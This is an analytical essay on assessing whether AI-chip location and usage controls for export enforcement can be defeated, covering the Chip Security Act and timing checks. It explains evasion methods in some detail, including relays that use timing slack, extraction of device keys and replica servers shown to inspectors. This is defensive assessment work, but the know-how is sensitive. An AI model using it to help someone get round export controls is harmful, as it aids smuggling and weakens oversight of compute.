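# Testing whether location and usage controls on AI chips can be defeated

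## What are location and usage controls on AI chips?

AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, that companies use to train and run large AI models. A location control uses the chip, or software beside it, to provide evidence of where the chip is. A usage control reports or limits what the chip computes, for how long, or for whom. The operator physically holds and runs the chip, and the verifier, which could be a regulator, an exporter, the chipmaker or an auditor, checks the evidence. Defeating a control means making it stop working or give a false result. Chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders, but O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that here the user may be the attacker. The operator can keep the chip on a workbench for months and may have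 strong reasons to want the control to fail.

The demand for such controls comes mainly from export law. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, but the rules govern the sale, and a buyer in a permitted country can then ship the chips elsewhere. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers were diverted to China through Malaysia and Singapore using false paperwork. In another case, US prosecutors allege that about $510 million of servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Investigators usually reconstruct such routes long afterwards from shipping and payment records. Congress is now close to legislating. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher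 curbs on Nvidia* reported in December 2026 that leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill.

Knowing where a chip is does not show who benefits from it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can rent computing time on chips located legally in another country without importing any. Usage controls could also help verify treaties. If two rival states agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want proof that the other was complying, and a record of what the chips had computed could supply some of it.

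### The parts that most designs share

Nearly every design relies on a device key, a secret number stored inside the chip that the chip uses to sign the messages it sends. Anyone can check a signature using a matching public number, which is kept in a register of chips, but the public number can't be used to produce a signature. O'Gara and colleagues think the scheme is strongest when the chip generates both numbers itself, so that the secret number has never existed anywhere else.

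An attestation is a signed statement from the chip about its identity and the software it runs. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares this to the serial number that a mobile phone sends when it joins a network, which the network checks against a list of stolen phones. A chip also signs its attestation, so knowing its serial number is not enough to impersonate it.

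Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. With secure boot, the chip starts only firmware that carries a valid signature from its maker. Attestation lets someone check remotely which software is running. Neither secure boot nor attestation shows that the software is free of mistakes. An interlock is a circuit that stops the chip from computing unless some condition holds, such as a recent successful location check.

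### The main designs

The best-studied location control measures how quickly a chip replies to a landmark server, a computer at a known place. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, this time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and using several landmarks narrows the area. A tester cannot accept a chip's own GPS reading as evidence, even though satellite positioning would be far more precise, because one research team falsified GPS signals for about $200. Timing locates a chip only to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km. That is often enough to rule out a forbidden country, but hardly enough around Gdansk in Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. IAPS estimates that export controls would need several dozen landmarks at most, which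 would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Monitoring software needs no new hardware. The operator installs a program on the server that houses the chips, and the program reports the chips' identity, health and activity to a central service, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does. But the operator controls the server and, as Rajaraman and colleagues note, can remove the program.

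Licences that expire are a usage control. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system with a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a signed file that permits a stated amount of computing. The meter estimates the work done by counting something such as clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows or halts the chip until the operator obtains a new licence. The chip checks the issuer's signature itself, against a public key in memory that nobody can alter. Each licence names one chip, which prevents sharing, and has a higher number than the previous licence, which prevents reuse. These precautions protect the licence file but not the meter or the throttle, which an operator could attack instead.

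Limits on clusters rely on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed. In one version, the maker assembles a fixed set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside and only slow links to the outside. In the other, each chip checks the identity of its neighbours and accepts connections up to a cap, which a trusted authority can raise or lower. Neither version would affect small users much. Both restrict large-scale training only indirectly, by limiting communication between chips. If developers learn to train well over slow links, the limits could work as designed and still not prevent large-scale training.

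The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them, sign statements about them and, if its owners choose, enforce rules. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key used to sign statements, and it could also permanently destroy the AI chip. The rules are stored in firmware, so they can be changed. One option is to block any chip that has not installed an update within, say, three months. A flexHEG can therefore provide a protected place to run different controls, such as a location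 check, a licence or a cluster limit.

### One location check from start to finish

In an example from IAPS, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo. The register holds the chip's public key, owner and declared location. The nearest landmark is in Osaka.

The landmark sends a challenge, which should be a fresh random number at an unpredictable moment so that nobody can prepare the answer. The chip signs it with the device key and replies. From the delay, the landmark works out that the chip is at most 933 km away. The verifier then looks up the chip in the register: the signature belongs to the right chip, and the distance fits Tokyo. China lies outside the circle, so the verifier accepts the result. (Part of North Korea lies inside it. IAPS sets that possibility aside because a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under five milliseconds, which is a judgement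 about networks and not a measurement.)

Suppose the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The reply now takes longer, and the ceiling on the chip's possible distance rises to 4,848 km, a circle that includes China and many other places. The verifier can no longer rule China out, but can't conclude that the chip is there, since a chip in Tokyo on a congested line could produce the same reading. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using timing as a continuous first line of detection and following up with a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

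An attacker can interfere with this sequence in three ways. Disabling stops the control, or one of its steps, from producing results. Tampering alters the chip, its firmware or the verifier's equipment so that the control no longer works as designed. Manipulation leaves the control intact but gives it false information or false surroundings. The difference matters to a tester because each leaves different traces. A broken seal may show that somebody opened a chip, but seals can't detect a relay, which forwards challenges and replies between an approved place and an untouched chip somewhere else.

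| Step | Disabling | Tampering | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The operator cuts the connection | An intruder alters the landmark's software | An impostor poses as the landmark |
| Signed reply | The operator switches off the program that answers | The operator extracts the device key or changes the firmware | The chip signs a challenge that a relay has forwarded |
| Timing | Lost or delayed replies leave no usable measurement | An intruder alters the landmark's clock | An unusually fast private line makes the chip seem nearer |
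| Register | The chip has no entry | An insider changes an entry | The owner declares a false location |
| Decision | Nobody reviews missing results | An insider changes the pass mark | Plausible excuses persuade the verifier to relax the pass mark |
| Follow-up | The operator refuses entry | Somebody changes serial numbers | Inspectors see staged equipment |

The steps depend on one another, so the control is only as strong as the weakest of them. If an operator could copy the device key into another device in Tokyo, that device would receive the challenge, return a valid signature with excellent timing, and match the register, but the verifier would be wrong about where the chip is. More accurate timing would not prevent this. Similarly, a perfectly protected key does not help if the verifier receives no reply for a month and does nothing.

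The last step relies on human inspectors, who can also be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, which alleges that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas in place of servers already shipped to China. For a tester, this means that inspectors also need to check whether the equipment runs.

The weakest-step rule applies only to steps that rely on each other, and a verifier can also gather separate evidence. For instance, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking an operator at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which the operator can't fake over a network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six layers of verification, from features inside the chip to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, any one of which might expose a violation that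 the others miss. This works only if the layers are independent, since two checks that rely on the same device key both fail if that key leaks.

### Controls that report and controls that stop the chip

In the example, the chip keeps computing regardless of what the check finds. Nvidia's software cannot disable a GPU either, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. An operator who stops such a control from reporting therefore loses no computing power. The verifier sees only that a report is missing, which can have many innocent causes. The chip may be in transit or in a warehouse, the server may be under repair, or the owner may keep the whole data centre off the internet for security. A reporting control protects only to the extent that someone treats a missing report as a reason to investigate.

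An interlock stops a chip from computing unless it keeps passing location checks. Rajaraman and colleagues propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package and giving the chip a short "execution lease" after each check it passes. When the lease runs out, the chip stops computing until it passes another check. An operator therefore gains nothing by cutting the radio link and has to tamper with the interlock or manipulate the location evidence it relies on, both of which are probably harder than unplugging a cable.

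A false alarm does more harm when a control stops the chip than when it only reports a problem, which leads to a phone call or an inspection. When a check fails, PowerCATS, an earlier scheme that Rajaraman and colleagues adapt, erases a key that the chip needs to start again. Under the pass mark Rajaraman and colleagues set, about one in a thousand replies from a compliant chip arrives too late. With hourly checks, a chip that locked itself at its first failure would last about six weeks on average. They prefer a lease because it turns the same error into a short interruption, though short interruptions still add up in a cluster where thousands of chips work on one job.

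Attackers may also want the power to stop chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that they could turn an enforcement mechanism against legitimate users. Enforcement adds parts that need testing, too. A chip that must halt after a certain time without a successful check needs a trustworthy way to tell that the time has passed, whereas a scheme that only reports can rely on the landmark's clock alone.

### What exists today

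Several of the building blocks are already in commercial use. Baker and colleagues describe some versions of on-chip security features, such as secure boot, as already common because they protect customers against hackers. IAPS thinks the security modules in existing Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support timed location checks after a firmware update. Intel sells licences that unlock certain functions of its processors under the name Intel On Demand, although a customer who might try to avoid a fee is a much less serious threat than a state-backed smuggler.

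Monitoring software is the only complete control that customers run. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia's version uses network delays to help estimate where GPUs are, so a rudimentary form of timing is already in use. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing's likely effectiveness for enforcing export rules as high, but they rate its maturity as "Novel", meaning that existing technology could support this use and nobody has yet adopted it.

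The other controls, including expiring licences and adjustable cluster caps on AI chips, are still only proposals. So is flexHEG, and Petrie and colleagues concede that its early versions may have to compromise on security. The 5G scheme has only been simulated, and its check against a false base station has not even been simulated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a flexHEG-style location check, mounted beside the chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

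These proposals can look closer to completion than they are because they use familiar components. O'Gara and colleagues observe that the secure memory, counters and protected enclaves in the designs were developed to counter different threats. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling, so it is much harder to seal in a box. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research has made substantial progress, determined states could get around both the on-chip features and the devices attached to chips. They call for pilot programmes and for red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf, to find out how.

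## What must an assessment establish, and against which attackers?

The Chip Security Act would legally require the US Department of Commerce to do this kind of testing. Commerce includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls on chips. The core of the bill's assessment clause has hardly changed since the original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. For each protective method it examines, Commerce would have to assess the costs, including any loss of performance and any new vulnerabilities it might introduce, and the benefits, such as better compliance with export law. It would also have to analyse how susceptible the method is to "tampering, disabling, or other forms of manipulation" and estimate what it would cost to get around the method at scale.

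A control can be susceptible to tampering and still be impractical to defeat at scale. Suppose a specialist laboratory needs three months per chip to defeat a control. A smuggler with thousands of chips could defeat it on very few of them. Another control might take two years to defeat the first time and a minute per chip after that. Engineers call this a class break, meaning a defeat that, once found, is easy to repeat on every chip of the same design. If testers reported only whether they had succeeded, both controls would get the same grade.

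Read literally, the clause also fails to require Commerce to test the basic location check. It requires Commerce to examine only methods that prevent tampering with chips, plus any others it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. These methods reinforce the location check, and it is hard to judge their value without knowing how the check fails on its own, so a sensible assessor would test both.

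### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. It has the same assessment clause but requires Commerce to coordinate with the Secretary of Defense. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute for the earlier House text, relaxed the deadlines and added a list of acceptable controls. Huizenga drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) to attach the Act to that year's defence bill, but the attempt failed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

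The newest public wording of the Act is in an amendment that Huizenga offered to the 2026 defence bill on 28 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would also include the Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main deadlines in the committee's version and compares them with the original ones, though Rehman disclaims any legal expertise.

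| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year | One year, following a first report at 210 days |
| Assessment of tampering | One year | Two years | Two years | Two years, then yearly for three years |
| Reports of tampering | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional for Commerce |
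| Stronger controls, within two years of the assessment | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | "shall" | "may" | "may" |

In each version of the bill, Commerce must impose a control before it must report how easily the control fails. The gap was about six months in the original bill and has since grown to a year. If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters would need a basic control by December 2027, the tampering assessment would be due in December 2028, and stronger controls might not arrive until late 2030. The June amendment adds an earlier assessment, due at 210 days, but it covers the choice of controls, their costs and incentives for industry to adopt them. It mentions robustness only as a direction for future research. Commerce would be free to test for tampering during those 210 days, and testing would be by far the cheapest then because exporters would not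 yet have built anything to comply with the rule.

The duty to report tampering has become broader but weaker. The May 2025 bill required a licence holder to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, instead requires a report to BIS whenever a control fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The difference matters most when an operator switches the control off, because the missing confirmation would trigger a report under the committee's text but is hardly "credible information" of anything. The June amendment keeps the broader trigger but says only that Commerce's final rule "may" include it, so BIS might never hear of a disabled control.

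Both later texts also allow a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the control, without specifying how many days. A diversion like the one prosecutors allege took place in spring 2025 could begin and end within a one-month grace period.

Since the July 2025 draft, the bill has also had a clause on kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It says the Act must not be read as directing Commerce to require controls that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. That is narrower than a ban, and the June amendment separately preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. Another clause says the Act does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical hardware changes. The Act would therefore not require interlocks, the proposed 5G radio or the flexHEG enclosure.

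The controls that Commerce can demand also vary widely. The acceptable ones include periodic inspections at the approved site, timed checks through a landmark server, and periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. (The June amendment calls these certifications "attestations", meaning a company's statement rather than a message signed by a chip.) Commerce may also accept other mechanisms. An assessor will therefore test paperwork and inspection routines as well as keys, firmware and software.

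The June amendment largely drops usage controls from the assessment. The original bill required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The amendment mentions neither. Commerce could still examine them as other methods of preventing unauthorised use, but it would not have to. Governments that hope to verify a treaty on AI training therefore can't count on this assessment to show whether the chips' records would be trustworthy.

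The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to add it to the final defence bill, with "minimal changes". Congress had not released the final text and still had to pass the bill, though it has passed its annual defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland wrote that exported chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the Act still allows a choice between technical and non-technical controls.

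### The dispute over feasibility

The chip industry's main objection has been that the controls might not work at all. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association. The bill's sponsors had said since May 2025 that the technology existed.

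In November Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed with the sponsors, saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and the association represents companies that would have to comply with it, so both have reasons to overstate their case. But their statements hardly contradict each other, since Nvidia's engineers may be able to build a timed location check that nobody has tested at scale. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's maturity as "Novel", which fits both statements. The word "infeasible" has become hard to defend, at least for simple reporting, because, according to Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require foreign companies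 that rent out its chips to install its own tracking software.

Neither side addressed whether an operator could defeat the control. A program that is easy to install may also be easy to remove. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats the viability of location verification and its value for enforcement as separate matters, which seems right.

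The dispute still matters in practice, because the Act requires Commerce to use techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. If Commerce accepted the association's view of timed checks, it would still have to secure exported chips, and would probably fall back on inspections and company certifications. Those are certainly feasible, but they have their own weaknesses, as the indictment over replica servers shows.

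### What the text leaves undefined

The June amendment does not specify which attackers a control must withstand. It says the assessment should help to identify "smuggling intermediaries", and it defines the destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds. An intermediary may be a few people with a warehouse, while an embargoed country may have its own chip industry and intelligence services. The amendment mentions threat models, which describe who might attack and with what means, only once, in a list of research that Commerce might support "where necessary".

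The bill is just as vague about what counts as passing. The basic control must allow "reliable verification", and a company that certifies its own chips must keep them under "sufficiently secure control". No version of the bill defines these phrases with a probability, a budget or a number of chips. "At-scale" could mean a single container of servers or everything a country can buy in a year.

There are decent reasons to keep such numbers out of a statute. They would go out of date, and attackers could use them to work out how much they need to spend. The amendment lets Commerce vary its requirements by region and by party, and put sensitive findings in a classified annex. But someone still has to choose the numbers before testing starts, and can do so without realizing it. If Commerce gives its testers two weeks and a single chip, it has assumed an attacker with few resources, even if its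 report later discusses state attackers.

### Four kinds of attacker

The table describes four attackers that a test plan could assume. The budgets and quantities are planning assumptions, which an assessor should replace wherever investigators have better evidence.

| Attacker | Access | Budget | Chips | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Holds the servers for days or weeks and may never switch them on | Some part of the profit on a shipment | Hundreds to thousands | High until delivery, then low |
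| Cloud operator | Runs the chips for years and controls the servers and network | Some part of its rental income | Thousands to tens of thousands | High throughout, since it needs further supplies |
| Well-funded company | As the cloud operator, with a laboratory and chips to spare for experiments | Tens of millions of dollars | Tens of thousands | High if it does business abroad |
| State | Any of the above, with insiders, stolen designs and pressure on suppliers | Not limited by resale profits | Whatever it can obtain | Low for chips already at home, high under a treaty |

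Resellers appear in most of the known cases. Their alleged methods are mostly unsophisticated, such as false paperwork, switched labels and dummy servers, but this may only be because they have met little resistance. Some may have the money for more sophisticated methods. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article, cites a case in which prosecutors allege a plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. (That would be about $283,000 each, so the 600 items were probably servers.) In the larger case from spring 2025, one percent of the alleged $510 million would be about $5 million, enough to pay for serious engineering.

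Unlike a reseller, a cloud operator has a real data centre at an approved address, where it can keep some equipment to answer checks and show to visitors. But if the operator rents its chips to forbidden customers remotely, a location check won't detect this, so usage controls are more important to test against this attacker.

A company with a laboratory can open chips, ruin dozens while learning to defeat their controls, and hire people who used to design them. The main deterrent is the prospect of losing suppliers and foreign customers if someone finds out. A verifier that rarely detects attacks removes that deterrent, which is one reason to test the verifier's response as well as the chip.

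States can do all of this and can also recruit insiders at the chipmaker or the verifier. The flexHEG enclosure is meant to resist such attackers, though Baker and colleagues doubt that any device of this kind could do so yet.

A state's need for secrecy depends on what it would lose if discovered. If it has already smuggled chips onto its own territory, it would lose little beyond the supply route. A state under a treaty has to avoid discovery, because the other side may respond by abandoning the agreement. A control that leaves clear evidence of tampering could therefore deter a state under a treaty but be nearly useless against one that already has smuggled chips.

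These attackers can also cooperate. A state might find a way to defeat a control and give it to resellers, or a laboratory might sell one as a finished product to buyers who don't understand how it works. Test plans should therefore record the skill needed to discover a method separately from the skill needed to repeat it.

### What a tester can measure

The assessment clause gives Commerce subjects to cover without saying what to measure. Six measurable criteria follow from it fairly directly.

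The most basic thing an assessment must establish is the cost per chip, which is everything an attacker spends on finding and applying a defeat, divided by the number of chips on which it works. Testers can record their own hours, equipment and ruined chips, and should also count any computing power lost to the defeat. The result means little until it is compared with what a diverted chip is worth to the attacker. For a reseller, that is the profit on the sale, while a state may care only about what the chip can compute.

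A class break is an attack that, once developed, is easy to repeat on other chips of the same design. Testing for one requires a separate trial. After one team defeats the control, the assessor can give that team's method and fresh chips of the same design to a less skilled team, then measure how long the second team takes. If the first success took a year and the next takes an afternoon, the attack is a class break. Designers can lower this risk by giving every chip its own device key, so that extracting one key exposes only one chip, but this does not help if all the chips share a firmware flaw.

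Detectability covers what the verifier would notice and how soon. An assessor could mix chips whose controls have been defeated with untouched ones, then ask the verifier to identify them without being told which are which. Inspections need testing too. Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, and argues that inspectors must come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do, because otherwise an operator can move incriminating objects off the site first. To test this, an assessor would compare the notice inspectors give with the time an operator needs to move or borrow a few hundred servers.

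Every control will probably fail at some point, so an assessment should also test recovery. It should measure how long it takes to close a defeat after discovering it, and what share of the chips already in use the repair reaches. A firmware update can repair many flaws, but if the flaw is in the circuitry itself, only new chips will be free of it. The operator of a diverted chip also has no reason to install an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking chips that miss their updates. Under the June amendment, however, the Act cannot be read as requiring such a block, because the block hinders what the chip can do.

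Whether people still take the control seriously after a year depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose that a million chips are abroad and a thousand of them have been diverted. A monthly check that catches 90 percent of the diverted chips and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would give the verifier 900 true alarms and 999 false ones every month. The verifier could not tell them apart without further work.

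The government may not have the staff for that. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million over 2026 to 2031, for the equivalent of ten full-time employees. The estimate covers their work on regulations, licence applications, unlicensed exporters and reports to Congress, but does not separately list following up failed checks. Even if all ten worked only on alarms, each would have about 190 a month to follow up.

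Testing whether the false-alarm rate is acceptable is relatively easy. If about 3,000 independent checks on compliant chips produced no false alarms, that would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. But congested networks tend to produce late replies in bunches, so the checks would not be fully independent, and a realistic trial would have to run longer and cover many sites.

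The last criterion is that the control must not create new dangers for honest users. The relevant attacker is an outsider, perhaps a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, who wants to use the control against the chip's owner. A new program with deep access to the server gives this attacker another target. The June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be valuable to thieves and spies. A fair test compares the same system with and without the control, and includes the verifier's own computers. The Act's wording on this point has become slightly more permissive. The July 2025 draft said that the Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the June amendment says "meaningfully undermine".

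No control is likely to do best on all six. A strict time limit on replies catches more diverted chips but also produces more false alarms. A channel for quick repairs helps recovery, but whoever takes it over can reach every chip at once. Reducing the results to a single grade would hide these trade-offs from the people who have to weigh them.

### Raising a smuggler's costs and withstanding a state

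Supporters of location controls often aim only to make smuggling slower, riskier and less profitable. A control that achieves this can still fail at treaty verification, which is much more demanding because the control would have to produce trustworthy evidence while a government tries to falsify it.

The same control can deter a reseller but not a state, because a state can spread the cost of finding an attack over more chips and doesn't need to make a profit. In an invented example, finding a way to defeat a timed location check costs $5 million, and applying it costs another $200 per chip. A reseller has 600 chips and expects to make $5,000 on each, or $3 million in all. Defeating the check would cost the reseller $5.12 million, or about $8,500 per chip, which is more than the expected profit. A state that wants 100,000 chips would pay $25 million, or $250 per chip, which is small compared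 with the price of the hardware.

The reseller's failure may also be temporary. If the state shares its method, or a laboratory sells one for a small fee, the reseller's cost falls to little more than $200 per chip and smuggling becomes profitable again. A pass against resellers is therefore valid only while nobody supplies them with a working method. An assessor could state this condition next to the result and repeat the test when there are signs that a method is circulating. The yearly reassessment in the June amendment would be a natural time to repeat it, but the reassessments end after three years, and a method could spread in weeks.

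A control could withstand a state by preventing it from making a chip in a forbidden country appear to be in a permitted one, or by preventing it from using the chip at all. A control that only reports can at best do the first. If the reports stopped, the verifier could refuse the buyer's next order or investigate the people who sold the chips, but would not get the computing power back. The Act does not direct Commerce to require controls that hinder a chip's functionality, so Commerce would not have to demand more than the first.

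For ordinary exports that may be enough. Commerce could set a moderate pass mark for companies with a long record of compliance, and combine timed checks with short-notice inspections in countries through which smugglers have shipped chips. The amendment seems to allow this, since it permits requirements to vary by region and party. Two states relying on chips to verify a treaty would have less room for such adjustments. Each would have to assume that the other was the attacker, so they would learn almost nothing from a pass against resellers.

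## Can a timing-based location check be deceived?

Physics limits how far an attacker can distort a timed location check. During the round-trip time *t*, the signal covers the distance between the landmark server and the chip twice. If the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than:

distance ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal from a landmark in Singapore to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen and back would travel 5,200 km, which takes at least 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum and 26 ms through fibre. If the landmark gets a correctly signed reply after 5 ms, the chip must be within 750 km, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light, so it can't be in Shenzhen.

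A verifier who wants to rule out all of China has to base the time limit on the distance to its nearest point, whatever the most likely destination is. The southern tip of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply would have to arrive within about 13 ms.

An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because that would require answering a challenge before it arrives. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021) describes a system for locating the servers of Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Each challenge contains a fresh random number, so a server can fake a longer distance but not a shorter one.

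A chip therefore cannot gain approval by delaying its replies if the verifier sets a firm time limit, as IAPS recommends. The delay can still be mistaken for ordinary network congestion. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that a long delay could make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe, and so prompt an investigation.

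Adding delay helps an attacker more when the verifier estimates the chip's position than when it only rules places out. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which Gill and colleagues used delay alone to shift a machine's estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. A tester should find out which method a control uses, because good results for one don't show that the other is secure.

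### Which speed to assume

In the IAPS example of the chip in Tokyo, the delay measured from the landmark in Osaka puts the chip at most 933 km away if signals travel at fibre speed. If they travel at the speed of light, the same delay allows up to 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the verifier could no longer rule out China, even though the chip is where it should be. IAPS tried the light-speed assumption on real delays and thinks it might fail to clear correctly located chips more than half the time.

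If the check assumes that signals travel at fibre speed, an attacker with a faster link, such as a laser link through satellites, could deceive it. IAPS considers this possible but difficult, partly because switching between fibre and laser or radio adds delay.

Some designs calculate distance using the slower speeds found on the ordinary internet. In a later implementation outline from IAPS, the landmarks time messages to one another to work out how to convert delays into distances. This narrows the area in which the chip could be, but it removes the physical guarantee, because a private fibre line can be faster than the ordinary internet. A private line still can't beat a limit calculated at fibre speed. IAPS very roughly estimates that leasing such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which many attackers could afford.

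### What the landmark is timing

The formula gives the distance to whatever device signed the reply. That device is certain to be the chip only if the device key exists nowhere else. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key.

Most AI chips can't run the exchange with the landmark themselves, so the server's central processor (CPU) does this for them. IAPS stresses that the CPU should only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed, and must not be able to sign them itself. If the CPU could sign them, the landmark would be timing the CPU, and the AI chip could be somewhere else even if nobody had extracted its key.

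The check also depends on trustworthy landmarks. If one fast reply is enough to clear a chip, an attacker who controls one landmark can clear any chip. Requiring several landmarks to agree makes this harder, and simulations by Kohls and Diaz give some idea of how much. In their system, servers time one another, and any server may give false information. Without cross-checks, attackers who controlled 5 percent of the servers got false locations accepted between a third and half of the time. When the system also checked whether the timings were plausible given the servers' claimed locations, attackers needed more than 30 percent of the servers. Landmarks run by a government or chipmaker should be harder to take over than servers on an open network, though IAPS warns that any landmark inside a hostile country would be exposed.

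### How slack lets a relay pass

A relay can't get around the distance limit either. If equipment in Singapore forwards challenges to a chip in Shenzhen, the round trip between them through fibre adds at least 26 ms to the reply time. The relay succeeds only if the verifier accepts replies that late.

Verifiers have to accept some late replies because honest response times vary. Suppose that chips in a Singapore data centre can answer in 2 ms but sometimes take 6 ms. To avoid repeatedly rejecting honest chips, a verifier sets the limit at 6 ms. The difference between the limit and the fastest honest reply, here 4 ms, is the slack. A chip elsewhere that would answer in 2 ms without any extra cable can use this slack to relay messages over 400 km of cable in each direction.

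Rajaraman and colleagues express it as a formula:

hideable distance = fibre speed × (acceptance threshold − fastest honest reply) / 2

Each millisecond of slack therefore allows about 100 km of relay to go undetected. A long delay doesn't weaken the check if it is predictable. When Rajaraman and colleagues added 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the 5G network in their simulation, the threshold rose from 5.72 to 15.95 ms, but the slack stayed at about 2.6 ms because the fibre slowed honest and relayed replies equally.

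### What the 5G simulations found

Rajaraman and colleagues compared two ways of running the 5G link to the chip. A base station gives each device turns to transmit. In their version of default 5G, the kind that most public networks run, a turn comes every 10 ms, and in 5G CATS every 1.25 ms. For each version, they simulated 20 cells (a cell is the area one base station serves) with 1,000 checks per cell, using the pass mark that rejects one honest reply in a thousand.

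The slack was 2.60 ms for 5G CATS, so by the formula an attacker could hide a relay of about 260 km. For default 5G, the slack was 39.28 ms, enough to hide a relay of about 3,900 km. A simulation then tested how many replies the verifier would reject with relays of different lengths.

| Relay length | Extra delay in fibre | Rejected, default 5G | Rejected, 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 0.1% | 0.1% |
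| 250 km | 2.5 ms | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 5 ms | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 0.4% | 100% |
| 1,500 km | 15 ms | 51% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 20 ms | 100% | 100% |

For 5G CATS, the formula and the simulation agree well. The simulated verifier rejected 27 percent of replies relayed over 150 km and all of them from 300 km, close to the formula's estimate of 260 km.

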